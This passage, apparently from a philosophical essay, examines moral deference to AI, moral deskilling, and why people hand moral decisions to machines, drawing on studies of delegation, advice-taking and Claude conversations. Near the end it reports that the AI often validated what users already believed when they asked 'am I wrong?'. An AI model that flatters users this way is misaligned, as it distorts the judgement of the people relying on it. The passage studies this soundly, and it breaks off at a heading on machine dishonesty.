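Anna also has to decide what to do with her own view once she has heard the AI's. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, the philosopher Benjamin Lange discusses a view he calls AI preemptionism, on which the verdict of a reliable AI replaces the user's own reasons. The argument for it is that if the AI is right more often than she is, letting her judgement influence the result will tend to make it worse. Lange prefers what he calls the total evidence view, which counts the verdict as one reason among others. He is writing about expert judgements in general, such as medical diagnoses, rather than moral ones specifically.

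The two views can lead to different actions. In the earlier example, the AI is right 90% of the time and Anna 80%. The AI says that her father should move, and Anna thinks he should stay. Normally, she should move him under either view. But suppose that this time she has unusually good evidence, the kind that makes her right 95% of the time. Under preemptionism, she should set that evidence aside and move him. If she counts it, the odds that he should stay are 19 to 9, or about 68%.

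The two views also differ when Anna and the AI agree. On the total evidence view, her ordinary judgement and the AI's verdict together make it about 97% likely that he should move. On preemptionism, the likelihood stays at 90% because her own opinion no longer counts. Suppose she would let his room to a lodger only if she were at least 95% sure that he should move. She should then let the room on the total evidence view, but keep it free on preemptionism.

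Lange gives four circumstances in which users should withhold or reconsider deference:

- The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the AI.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has reasons that the AI probably didn't consider.

Otherwise she should defer. Anna would usually do as the AI said, but she would have to keep thinking about the question to notice when one of these circumstances arose. Under full substitution, she wouldn't be thinking about it.

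The validation requirement is especially hard to meet in ethics, where there is no agreed list of right answers. So under Lange's rule, Anna may defer to the AI about the risk of an accident at home but not, for now, about how much an old wish should count. A defender of substitution can fairly object that nobody has validated Anna either. The rule therefore only removes the presumption in favour of the AI, and gives her no particular reason to trust herself on that question.

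### Whether an explanation helps

An AI might avoid this problem by also giving its reasons. Sliwa points out that people can learn reasons from others as well as conclusions. If someone tells Anna that a remark was wrong because it was cruel, she learns both that it was wrong and why. Fileva replies that if the listener understands the reasons, her belief rests on them instead of the speaker's word, and she would keep it even if the speaker changed his mind. On this account, a successful explanation turns deference into advice that the listener has made her own.

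But Anna could take the explanation on trust, just as she took the verdict. Hills's list of abilities suggests a way to tell whether she has understood it. Suppose the AI explains that her father's wish shouldn't settle the matter because he didn't foresee the danger. Anna repeats this to her brother, who asks, "What if he had foreseen it, and said he would rather risk a fire than go?" She has understood the explanation, and not just memorised it, if she can answer without asking the AI that the wish would then count for more, and that the danger to the neighbours would become the main reason for moving him.

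Hills thinks people acquire these abilities through practice, so someone who took no part in the reasoning is more likely to have to ask. Still, people can understand a mathematical proof they could never have found. An explanation can make up for what deference lacks if the reader works through it, tests it on other cases and is prepared to reject it. The experiments by Landes, Francis and Everett suggest that many readers may not do this.

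Some of what Anna needs to understand may be impossible to convey in an explanation. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* criticises Hills's account for neglecting the importance of first-hand experience. Anna has sat with her father at three in the morning when he didn't know where he was. That may have taught her something about what a strange room would be like for him that she couldn't learn from a paragraph about disorientation in dementia.

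### Whether the AI could be part of Anna's mind

Another reply is that Anna isn't relying on anyone else's word, because the AI is part of her own mind. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a mind can extend beyond the body. Their example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes in a notebook what other people would remember. He always carries it and trusts it without hesitation, so they count it as part of his memory. If Anna consults the AI as readily as Otto consults his notebook, perhaps its judgements are hers too.

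The comparison is weak, because Otto's notebook contains what he once believed, while the AI may reach a conclusion Anna has never considered. But the reply fails even if the comparison holds. Howell considers a man with amnesia who learns that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie. He should probably believe it again. But if he had forgotten his moral views and learned that he used to think abortion wrong, it would be odd for him to adopt that view merely because he once held it. Deferring to one's own past moral views is therefore odd in the same way as deferring to other people's. If the AI were part of Anna, the verdict would be hers, but she still could not tell her friend why it was right.

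### Conscience and the all-knowing machine

The worry can extend beyond Anna's reasons to everything else that goes on inside a moral person. Beavers (2011), in *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism*, begins with the word "thinking". In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Beavers observes that as "thinking" came to mean a kind of computation, it lost its connection with thoughtfulness, insight and wisdom, so that he can call his phone smart without meaning that it is wise.

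Beavers fears that the same thing could happen to morality. Engineers judge a moral machine by its behaviour, for instance with a moral version of Turing's test for machine intelligence. If morality requires only correct behaviour, then a conscience is just one way of producing it, and a machine that behaves correctly without one is just as moral. Being responsible for a death would mean only having caused it, as a faulty brake might. He regards this as a form of ethical nihilism.

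If Anna owned the all-knowing machine he imagined and always obeyed it, she wouldn't need her conscience to tell her what was right or guilt to stop her from repeating a mistake. There would also be little point in asking for her reasons.

A defender of the machine could say that some of this would be a relief. Guilt hurts, and people who did less wrong would have less to feel guilty about. Anna would also still need her conscience. She could obey the verdict about the move and still snap at her father in the car or stop visiting after Christmas. The machine could tell her that these things were wrong, but she would have to make herself behave better.

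A critic could answer that guilt does more than prevent mistakes. When Anna feels guilty towards her father, she recognises that he had a claim on her, and a good outcome is no substitute for that recognition. Although Enoch defends deference, he explains its oddness in a similar way. Moral emotions tend to concern the particular thing that makes an act good or bad, rather than its goodness or badness in general. Being sorry that her father cried at the door is different from being sorry that she did whatever the AI called wrong. If Anna has only the AI's verdict, she may be capable only of the second feeling.

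Fileva doubts that missing emotion explains what is wrong with deference, because people can judge a disaster in a distant country to be terrible without being distraught, and nobody thinks their judgement is improper. But people expect more feeling from a daughter than from a stranger who reads the news.

Both answers are compatible with letting the machine decide. Beavers's conclusion follows only if correct behaviour is all that counts, while the argument from preventing harm requires only that correct behaviour count for more than whatever people lose by deferring. Someone could obey the machine about her father and still think something would be wrong with her if she didn't mind leaving him there.

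### When Anna could defer

Howell distinguishes several kinds of moral deference and finds them increasingly troubling in the order shown here.

| What Anna takes on trust | Example | How defensible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that matter morally | How likely her father is to hurt himself at home | As defensible as believing a doctor |
| What her own values imply | Whether a night carer is enough, given that she puts his wishes first | Fairly defensible, since she knows which values the AI used |
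| A verdict from her values, without knowing which ones | That she should move him this month | Less defensible, because she can't tell what decided it |
| A value she doesn't hold | That promises to people with dementia don't count | Least defensible |

Deference is easiest to defend when Anna has good reason to distrust her judgment on a particular occasion and her father would suffer from her mistake. If she hadn't slept for three nights, and had often come round to the AI's view after disagreeing with it, she could reasonably follow its advice to try a two-week stay. Telling her friend this would explain why she had acted responsibly, though not what made the stay right. The same answer would be much less convincing if she gave it about every decision for thirty years.

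She should be most reluctant to accept a new basic value on the AI's word. If it told her that promises to people with dementia don't count, the claim would conflict with her feelings and most of her beliefs, and she would have no independent way to tell whether it was an insight or an error. But people with bad basic values would benefit most from this kind of deference. A slaveholder with access to a better moral judge should have believed it when it told him that owning people was wrong. Enoch could trust Alon because he had disagreed with Alon before and later come to share his view. A slaveholder who had never doubted slavery would have had no such experience, and would probably have concluded that the judge was broken.

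## Whether people lose moral skill when they stop deciding

Anna can judge when to defer to the AI because she has made moral decisions since childhood. If the AI makes those decisions for her for the next thirty years, she may get worse at judging both her own problems and the AI's answers. Critics call this moral deskilling, which means losing skill in moral judgement, or never acquiring it, through lack of practice.

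### How practice builds moral skill

The philosopher Shannon Vallor first made the argument about soldiers. *The Future of Military Virtue* (Vallor, 2013) follows Aristotle in holding that people acquire virtues by practising them. A child learning to be honest starts by copying an honest person, and with practice learns whom to tell the truth, when, how, and how much of it. This skill isn't enough for virtue, because someone who has it can still lie, but a person without it will do harm even if she means well.

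*Rituals and Machines* (2019), an article on Vallor's later work, explains that a technology can weaken moral skill by giving people fewer chances to use it or by cutting them off from the feedback they need to learn from practice. Its example is a robot carer. A nurse has to know what a patient needs and how to provide it in a way that comforts him, which she can learn only by looking after patients. If a robot sits with Anna's father when he wakes frightened, the night nurse gets less practice at calming him. Vallor doesn't object to robots that take over exhausting tasks and leave nurses free to care for people.

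Anna would still get some feedback under a substitutive system, because she would see whether her father settled in. But she would have made no judgement of her own to compare with the result, so she would learn something about the AI's decisions but very little about her own judgement.

Giving people the final say does not guarantee that they get practice. Vallor describes supervisors of automated weapons who have a fraction of a second to veto an attack, or who watch dozens or hundreds of drones at once. They also tend to trust the computer over their own judgment. She asks how they would become fit to overrule it. A good supervisor has made many decisions of the same kind and learned from the mistakes, but new supervisors can't get that experience once the machine makes those decisions.

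*Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence*, a research plan from the Australian National University, describes a second way people could lose moral skill. Suppose a country replaced its highest court with an AI that ruled without giving reasons. Lawyers would become good at predicting the AI and worse at thinking about what justice requires. An AI that explained its rulings would avoid this problem if lawyers studied the explanations.

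The same plan leaves open the possibility that people can acquire moral judgement by purely intellectual means. If so, novels, arguments and other people's stories could make up for some of the lost practice. Anna would also keep practising part of morality whatever the AI decided, because she would have to be patient with her father in the car.

Vallor's argument applies better to small decisions than to large ones. Most people decide whether to move a parent into a care home only once or twice, too seldom to become good at it. Whatever skill Anna brings to the question comes from thousands of smaller decisions, such as when to tell her brother something he doesn't want to hear. People can easily hand over these small decisions without noticing, for example by letting a chatbot write their messages.

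### Losing a skill and never forming one

Suppose Anna has a fifteen-year-old son, and both start following the AI today. In ten years she may be out of practice, but she will have decades of experience and might recover quickly. Her son will have no earlier skill to recover. Children and trainees are therefore at greater risk than experienced adults, and their loss is harder to detect because nobody knows how skilled they would have become.

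In *Against Moral Deference*, Yang (2026) would stop children from relying too heavily on artificial moral agents, but trusts adults to stay engaged and to resume practising whenever they feel the need. But adults may not feel the need. As long as the AI decides well, Anna's declining judgement causes no harm that would alert her to it. Adults are also beginners whenever they take on a new role. Anna had plenty of moral experience when her father fell ill, but none of looking after someone with dementia.

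According to Green's *Artificial intelligence decision making and moral deskilling*, airline pilots keep up their skills by leaving the uneventful parts of a flight to the autopilot and handling the take-offs and landings, which are the hardest parts, themselves. Green suggests that people likewise need to keep their skill for the hardest moral situations. But moral difficulties are harder to anticipate than a landing, because they often look like routine errands, and noticing them is part of the skill. For example, someone who asks an agent to "sort out Dad's care" may already have overlooked the difficult moral decisions involved.

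The loss of moral skill could also pass from one generation to the next. If children learn honesty by copying honest adults, they need to see those adults make decisions, including bad ones. A parent who consults the AI about every awkward conversation can still teach a child to be kind, but the child will see much less of how the parent works out what kindness requires.

### Practical wisdom as part of a good life

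Some philosophers think this loss would be bad even if the AI never failed. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, suppose for the sake of argument that machines reason better about morality than people do. They point out that handing decisions over would make sense only if being good at moral reasoning were not a necessary part of a good human life. Aristotle thought it was necessary, and many philosophers still agree.

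Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman develop this view using Aristotle's idea of *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation requires and act on it. As Yang summarises their argument, a being flourishes by performing its distinctive function excellently, the distinctive function of human beings is reasoning well, and practical wisdom is a crucial part of reasoning well. A person who stops exercising practical wisdom therefore loses part of a good life, not just a means to one. Eisikovits and Feldman worry about ordinary decisions, such as whom to hire and who should get a loan, and their concern would remain even if an AI made those decisions more fairly than people.

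The first step is the easiest to reject, because someone can deny that humans have a function, or think that love and friendship matter more to a good life than judgement does. Vallor offers a comparison that doesn't depend on humans having a function. If factories could make everything that potters and carpenters make equally well, many people would still be sorry if nobody knew how to throw a pot. Vallor thinks moral skill has far more value of this kind than craft skill does.

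That seems right, but it doesn't settle how much risk other people should bear so that someone can practise. Unlike a potter, who spoils only her own clay while learning, Anna could harm her father. Even if practical wisdom is part of her good life, safety is part of his, and he never agreed to let her practise on him. The argument is most persuasive where practice poses little risk to other people, as in most small decisions.

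### Evidence from medicine and schools

The closest evidence that experienced people lose skill when they work with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. It compared only examinations done without the AI, from the three months before the AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

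This was not a randomised trial, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload might explain some of the fall. The estimate is also imprecise, and the data fit a true fall anywhere from under 2 to over 10 percentage points. If the AI did cause the fall, the result should also worry supporters of auxiliary enhancement, because the AI only pointed things out and the doctors still made every decision.

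A school experiment bears on the risk to beginners. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned nearly a thousand Turkish high school students to practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a version designed to give hints, or with neither. Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than those without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. The version that gave hints improved practice scores even more and largely avoided the harm to exam scores. The effect on learning may therefore depend more on how the AI helps than on whether it does, which favours something like the Socratic assistant over a system that gives verdicts.

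Neither study is about morality. Spotting an adenoma mostly takes attention and perception, and mathematics has answers that teachers can mark. Moral judgement might decline more slowly, because people use it in many parts of life. The decline might also be harder to notice, because no exam tests moral judgement.

There is still little research on how AI affects thinking in general. For *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026) collected 937 papers, of which 584 reported data. Only 21 of those were about recent AI tools, and they relied overwhelmingly on self-reports. Almost all their participants were university students or other adults, so they provide little evidence about children. The reviewers describe the erosion of higher-order thinking by AI as a hypothesis. They deliberately collected only papers on harm,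 so even many more such papers could not show whether AI does more harm than good. They also report that earlier fears of "digital dementia" were greatly exaggerated.

Direct evidence on moral skill is scarcer still. The Australian National University researchers proposed an experiment in which people would make the moral decisions in a task themselves, share them with a machine or leave them all to it, and would then have a chance to cheat. This would test whether people behave worse straight after delegating, but it wouldn't show whether they had lost moral skill, because a person can cheat while knowing that cheating is wrong. To detect deskilling, researchers would have to follow people's judgement over months of delegation, and no published study seems to have done so. The claim that AI erodes moral skill therefore rests on an argument about practice and on findings from other skills.

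### Why supporters of delegation should care

Even an excellent AI will sometimes be wrong, and people need moral skill to notice. Losing that skill therefore matters even to someone who cares only about good outcomes, who might otherwise think it no loss once something better replaces it. The engineering psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". As an automated system improves, its operators get less practice, and the cases it leaves for them when it fails get harder.

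The effect on Anna's ability to check the AI is easy to calculate. Take the earlier AI again, which is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions and whose errors are independent of hers. If her own accuracy is *s*, then the chance that she is right when the two disagree is:

0.1*s* / (0.1*s* + 0.9(1 − *s*))

The table starts from her earlier accuracy of 80% and shows what happens over a thousand decisions as her skill declines. The AI gets a hundred of those decisions wrong.

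| Anna's accuracy | AI mistakes she disputes | Correct verdicts she disputes | How often she is right when she disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 31% |
| 70% | 70 of 100 | 270 of 900 | 21% |
| 60% | 60 of 100 | 360 of 900 | 14% |

When a reviewer's accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, she misses twice as many of the AI's mistakes and raises twice as many false alarms. If a social worker spent a day looking into each disagreement, finding one real mistake would take about three days at 80% accuracy and seven days at 60%. A council with a limited budget would probably stop investigating the disagreements.

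A less skilled checker would also be slower to notice that the AI had got worse. Suppose an update cuts its accuracy from 90% to 80%. If Anna is right 80% of the time, her rate of disagreement with it rises from 26% to 32%. If she is right 60% of the time, the rate rises only from 42% to 44%. To have a good chance of detecting the change from disagreements alone, people with her original skill would need roughly 900 decisions before the update and 900 after it. People with the reduced skill would need nearly 10,000 in each period. People who were right only half the time could not detect the change this way, because they would disagree with the AI in half of cases both before and after the update.

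A person who got most of her moral opinions from the AI would probably share many of its mistakes and so dispute fewer of them. When she checked its verdicts, she would mostly be comparing them with opinions it had given her.

The decline could also reinforce itself, even though each step would be sensible given the ones before it. At 60% accuracy, Anna has even more reason to defer than she had at 80%, so she practices less and gets worse. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, expects something like this even from an AI that always acts in people's interests. Once the AI decides much better than they do, people get worse results by deciding for themselves, and they gradually lose the ability.

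A defender can answer that only some people need to stay skilled. Most patients can't check a diagnosis, and medicine works well enough because other doctors can. Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, criticises Vallor on related grounds. He argues that technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do than by stopping individuals from developing the right traits. On this view, it matters less whether Anna can still judge than whether the care service still has people who can examine a doubtful recommendation and the authority to stop it.

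This is a good answer for decisions that pass through institutions, but many of Anna's don't, such as what she says to her brother, and nobody will audit those. Green worries that very few people might be left who could tell when an AI was making mistakes. Those few would have a great deal of power, and everyone else would have to trust them much as they had trusted the AI. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that soldiers can responsibly use systems nobody fully understands if they have well-trained judgement. A targeting system might correctly identify an enemy fighter and still miss something that should make a soldier hold fire. If they are right, safe use of such systems depends on a skill that using them may weaken.

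### Whether people could keep the skill anyway

One reply is that AI would free people for harder and more valuable moral work. Yang imagines a hospital committee deciding who should receive an organ. An AI could compile the records, calculate each patient's chances and find similar past cases, which would leave the committee more time to discuss how to weigh the length of a life against its quality. At home, a robot that cooked and shopped might give parents more time with their children. Wood and Rebera partly support this reply by suggesting that judgement may be a limited resource, in which case it makes sense to save some of it for harder cases.

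But people may need the easy cases to become good at the hard ones. A committee member who had never read a medical file closely might not realise that "poor family support" meant one daughter with two jobs. Yang accepts that routine tasks have some value as training. People may also use the time they save for something else. The philosopher Albert Borgmann observed that someone who comes home tired may know that a walk would do her good and still choose to watch television. Yang thinks moral decisions are different because more is at stake and people know they will have to answer for them. That may be true for a hospital committee, but it is less convincing for everyday choices such as which eggs to buy.

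A second reply is that people could learn from the AI's example. The philosophers Tsai and Ku agree with Eisikovits and Feldman about the danger, and propose that people pay close attention to a superior AI's opinion but still make the decision themselves. Yang adds that each disagreement is a chance to learn, because the person either corrects her own reasoning or finds a fault in the AI's. Vallor doubted that military machines could be models of virtue, since they respond too fast and work too differently from people. A language model is easier to learn from than a missile system because it argues in ordinary words, but its example is limited because it never faces difficulties such as having to keep a promise when tired.

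The numbers support Yang's view, at least at first. Anna would be wrong in most of her early disagreements with the AI, so she would have many mistakes to learn from. But she has to reach her own view before she sees the AI's, or she may never find out that she would have disagreed.

The third reply is to make people practise on purpose. The Australian researchers suggest that an AI could pass a random sample of its decisions to people. Suppose a care service makes a thousand decisions a year and reserves a hundred of them for its staff. If the staff are right 80% of the time and the AI about 90%, the service should expect about ten more mistakes a year. Hospitals accept a similar risk when they let trainee surgeons operate, but they supervise the trainees closely, and families whose cases are in the sample would have good reason to ask for the same supervision.

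The service could avoid that problem by having staff decide every sampled case on paper while the AI's verdict took effect, then compare their decisions with the AI's and discuss the differences. Vallor would probably doubt this, because she thinks simulations lack the richness and seriousness that produce real virtue. People might well be careless with decisions that change nothing. But paper decisions about real families are closer to real decisions than a war game is, and the staff would see how each case turned out.

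Vallor would prefer to automate decisions only where human judgement is consistently and gravely inadequate, and to use AI elsewhere to help people improve. It could point out features of a situation, or patterns in their own decisions, that they have overlooked. For example, it might tell Anna that she gives in whenever her brother raises his voice.

All these remedies depend on people making the effort. *Rituals and Machines* objects that treating moral skill as a personal accomplishment puts too much blame on individuals for choosing the wrong technology. It draws instead on the Confucian idea of *li*, the shared rituals and manners through which people learn how to treat one another. Others can see when someone neglects these rituals and correct her. A family might make it a custom for everyone to say what they would do about Grandad before anyone asks the AI. Anna would find this easier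 to keep up than a private resolution, because her son would notice if she skipped it.

### How a population can change when no individual does

Moral AI might also change a society without making anyone less skilled or less kind. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) shows how this could happen in a mathematical model. The model's "moral AI" acts for its user without judging anything and can only cooperate, whereas an ordinary agent can also cheat.

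People in the model meet at random and play a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. In Ao and Wu's example, two cooperators get 3 each and two cheats get 1 each. If one cheats and the other cooperates, the cheat gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Some people are selfish and care only about these payoffs. Others, the conditional cooperators, value mutual cooperation for its own sake and will cooperate if they think the other person is likely enough to do so. Nobody can see which type anyone else is.

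With these payoffs, it makes sense for conditional cooperators to trust strangers only if they make up at least half the population. Suppose they make up 40%. Without AI, everyone cheats and gets 1. If a moral AI becomes available and people can see who is using it, 70% of the conditional cooperators in the model adopt it, because using it proves that they will cooperate to others of their type, who then cooperate too. Selfish people never adopt it, and they get 5 when they cheat someone who does.

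Everyone gains on average, but the selfish gain more. They now average about 2.1, while the conditional cooperators average about 1.3. Ao and Wu assume that types with higher payoffs become more common over time, as they would if people imitated the successful. The share of conditional cooperators therefore falls from 40% towards one sixth, although no individual's preferences change. At that point, even conditional cooperators no longer gain by adopting the moral AI, so everyone goes back to cheating and gets 1. The population then has fewer people who would have liked to cooperate than it had at the start.

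Small flaws in the technology would change where the decline stops. If people could see only 80% of the time which AI the other side was using, the decline would stop earlier, at about 21%. If the moral AI let its users cheat one time in ten, the decline would continue to about 16%, because the occasional chance to cheat would keep the AI attractive for longer.

The result depends on people having to deal with whomever they meet. If they can refuse, one stable outcome is that everybody uses the moral AI and turns away anyone who doesn't. Selfish people then gain nothing from their selfishness, and the decline stops. Outcomes in which they keep their advantage are also possible. In the model, a law requiring everyone to use the moral AI would also end that advantage, but it would bring back the objections to compulsion.

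Real preferences probably don't spread this way. Parents, schools and religions pass on values that bring no material advantage, and people often avoid those who have cheated others. The model also doesn't represent changes in moral skill, since its cooperators understand morality as well at the end as at the beginning. It matters for substitution because voluntary adoption could be unstable. If Anna's AI always deals honestly with care homes while the homes' agents are free to mislead it, the most scrupulous families may get the worst places.

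### An experiment that could settle the matter

A study of moral deskilling would need people who make many similar moral decisions, so that practice has a chance to matter. Care coordinators, who arrange support for families like Anna's, would be suitable. Researchers could recruit some with at least ten years' experience and some in their first month, and randomly assign each to one of four ways of working for a year:

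- deciding without AI
- deciding first, then seeing the AI's verdict and reconsidering
- seeing the AI's verdict first, then deciding
- carrying out what the AI decides

Every three months, the coordinators would work through new cases without the AI. The researchers would test abilities that people of different moral views can recognise. They would check whether a coordinator notices, for example, that a file never records what the father himself wants. They would also ask coordinators to explain a decision and say how it should change if one fact were different, which is close to Hills's test of understanding. Finally, they would check whether coordinators catch verdicts that the researchers have deliberately made faulty, for instance by having the AI confuse a patient's wishes with his son's. Assessors would mark the answers without knowing how each person had been working.

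The researchers would need about 300 coordinators per group to have a good chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70% if each judged only one spoiled verdict, and far fewer if each judged twenty. They would have to analyse experienced and new coordinators separately, because an average could hide serious harm to the new ones.

After the year, all the coordinators would work without AI for two months. If the experienced ones who had only carried out the AI's decisions did worse at first but recovered within weeks, delegation would be fairly safe for them as long as somebody could fill in when the AI broke down. If the beginners who had only carried out decisions were still far behind those who had decided for themselves, employers would have a strong reason to keep the AI away from trainees. And if coordinators who decided before seeing the AI's verdict did as well as those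 who had never used AI, people could keep their skill by spending a few minutes on each case before looking at the verdict.

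## Why people hand moral decisions over, and who answers for the result

Some people hand over a moral decision to avoid the few minutes it takes to decide a case before looking at the AI's verdict. Others want somebody else to have made the choice. The case for substitution assumes that people delegate in order to act better. The motive matters even to someone who cares only about results. If Anna wants her father to be well looked after, she will choose the most accurate system she can find and stop using it if it gets worse, but she has no reason to do either if she mainly wants something to blame.

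### From aversion to delegation

Early research suggested that hardly anyone would want to delegate moral decisions to a machine. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that people objected to machines making such decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the outcome was good. They apparently objected because they thought a machine could not fully think or feel.

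The aversion persists. *People are skeptical of AI's role in moral decision-making, study finds* (Shryock, 2025) describes University of Kent research in which people preferred human moral advisors to artificial ones that gave identical advice. Even participants who agreed with the AI expected to disagree with it in the future.

But most of this research only asked people for their opinion of a machine. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) gave participants a hard decision and a way to avoid making it. Each participant could send $5 to the Against Malaria Foundation, enough for one child's mosquito net, or $7 to Helen Keller International, enough to give seven children vitamin A. Both gifts reduce young children's risk of dying. The malaria charity would get the $5 unless the participant switched to the other charity within 20 seconds. The researchers paid out the donation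 for about one participant in ten.

Before choosing, half the participants could delegate the decision to an AI and half to another participant. Anyone who delegated would never learn which charity got the money. In study 1, with 800 people, mostly students in Karlsruhe, 17% of those offered the AI delegated, compared with 6.75% of those offered a person. Study 2 repeated the choice with 4,843 people in Germany and the United States, and for some of them the donation was hypothetical.

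| Group | Delegated to an AI | Delegated to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, real donation | 17% | 6.75% |
| Study 2, everyone | 27.8% | 18.32% |
| Study 2, real donation | 29.7% | 15.9% |
| Study 2, hypothetical donation | 25.9% | 20.7% |

Some participants might have avoided the human delegate because they didn't want to burden a stranger. Hüholt and Szech tested this with another 592 Americans. They told one group that the stranger had already chosen and would have nothing more to do. About as many people delegated to the stranger with this assurance as without it, and delegation to the AI was again higher. In study 1, delegation also showed no clear difference between participants choosing which charity would receive a donation and those choosing which donation the researchers would destroy.

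The results show that the aversion reported earlier poorly predicts what people do when the decision is theirs. Most people still decided for themselves, though, so the results aren't evidence of a general wish to be rid of moral decisions.

### An AI that was no better than a stranger

The AI in this experiment was a neural network that Hüholt and Szech had trained on the choices of participants who did not delegate. Because it imitated those participants, its decisions were no better than theirs. The participants also disagreed with one another. Among students in study 1 who decided for themselves which charity would receive the money, 56% picked vitamin A, while 65% of the Americans in study 2 picked mosquito nets. Delegating to the AI was therefore much like delegating to a random participant.

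Participants didn't know this, because the researchers told them nothing about how the AI worked. Yet when those in study 1 explained why they had delegated, 44% of the people who chose the AI wrote that it would make a better decision, compared with 4% of those who chose a human. People who chose a human more often mentioned handing over responsibility (44%, compared with 19% for the AI).

About as many people mentioned handing responsibility to the AI as to a person (about 13 and 12, out of 400 in each group). About 30 more chose the AI because they thought it would decide better, a reason only one person gave for choosing a human. The percentages seem to suggest that people use other people to escape responsibility and use AI to decide better, but they are shares of those who delegated, and many more people delegated to the AI.

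Those 30 may have been sincere, or they may have wanted a respectable reason to delegate. Study 2 offers some evidence for the second explanation. All its participants rated AI's ability to make moral decisions on a five-point scale. Among people who could delegate to the AI, the average was 2.63 when the donation was hypothetical and 2.81 when it was real. Among those who could delegate only to a person, it was 2.47 in both cases. Because participants were randomly assigned to these groups, the higher rating probably came from facing a real decision and being able to delegate it to an AI. Hüholt and Szech conclude that people think better of AI when this helps them justify leaving a hard choice to it.

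The difference is less than a fifth of a point, and even the highest average is below the midpoint of the scale. Besides having different stakes, the hypothetical version never required participants to pick a charity, even if they declined to delegate. Some of them may have given the matter less thought.

People who delegated also felt less responsible. Compared with those who decided for themselves, people who chose a human delegate rated their responsibility about three quarters of a point lower, and people who chose the AI rated it a full point lower. Delegating may make people feel less responsible, or people who feel less responsible may be more willing to delegate. In study 2, 41% of those who found the choice very difficult delegated, compared with 17% of those who found it very easy. This is consistent with delegating to get help or to have an excuse, since a person might want both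 when a question is hard.

People's stated motives are weak evidence. When participants in study 2 picked their reasons from a list, they were more likely to tick "hand over responsibility" if the donation was hypothetical. Perhaps people find this easier to admit when no child's health depends on the answer.

### Advice that only has to look good enough

Taking advice is a smaller step than delegating, but people can also use advice to hand over a decision. Someone who consults an AI to decide better should care whether it has been right before and whether its reasons are good. Landes and colleagues tested both factors in three experiments on moral advice.

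In the first study, 189 people in the UK read everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, a man has promised to sell his uncle an old laptop for $200, then finds that he could get $300 online. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers told half the participants that it came from Frederick Shields, a philosopher with a doctorate. Participants who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than those who read altruistic advice. Participants considered the philosopher more reliable than the AI, but his advice did not influence them more.

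In the second experiment, the AI first answered practical questions from 490 participants, giving half of them sensible answers and the other half nonsense. It told one participant, who had asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, that daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant would help. On a scale from −50 to 50, the group given sensible answers rated the advice at 38, and the other group rated it at −33. Then everyone received the same reasonable-sounding advice about the laptop or a used car. Both groups changed their answers to about the same extent, despite having rated the earlier advice so differently.

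In the third experiment, with 663 people, good reasons were no more persuasive than no reasons. When the AI instead recommended taking the $300 because laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated, people moved about 7 points in the opposite direction. Landes and colleagues think people ask only whether the advice seems good enough. Participants mostly denied that the recommendation had affected them.

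Justifying the advice made no difference in a related experiment either. According to *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), advice may offer people an easy way to escape a moral dilemma. That would apply to human advice as well, and in four studies for a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff found AI and human advisors about equally persuasive. People who had already made up their minds often changed them when the advice went the other way. The difference is that a chatbot is available at three in the morning, when Anna's friends are asleep.

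None of these participants had asked for moral advice, and nothing depended on their answers. People might consider an AI's reasons more carefully if they had asked it for advice about a parent. But the results fit a simple motive, saving effort, which has little to do with acting well or avoiding blame. They are hard to reconcile with the idea that users defer because they have established that the AI is a better judge.

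### What people ask of chatbots

The best data on real users come from Sharma and colleagues, whose study of Claude conversations found that people seldom outsource their moral judgement completely. The researchers looked more closely at nearly 7,900 conversations in which users outsourced it to a moderate or severe degree. Almost all these users asked for a verdict outright, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and they rarely disputed the answer. Most often, the AI judged somebody's character. In one group of conversations, it divided the blame between the parties by percentage.

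A person who asks "am I wrong?" during a quarrel may want the truth or an ally. User ratings give some reason to suspect they want an ally. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave higher than average approval to those with at least a moderate potential to distort beliefs, values or actions. Users could have approved because the advice was good, but Sharma and colleagues found that the AI often validated what people already believed.

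The researchers found no case of a user ending up with value judgements that weren't their own. But they could have found one only if the user said so in the same conversation, and people who lose their own view gradually may never realise it.

Regret over actions was easier to find, though still very rare. Some users sent a partner or relative a message the AI had written and came back upset, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "you made me do stupid things". They had asked for the message and sent it themselves, but they were already putting part of the blame on the AI.

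### Letting the machine be dishonest

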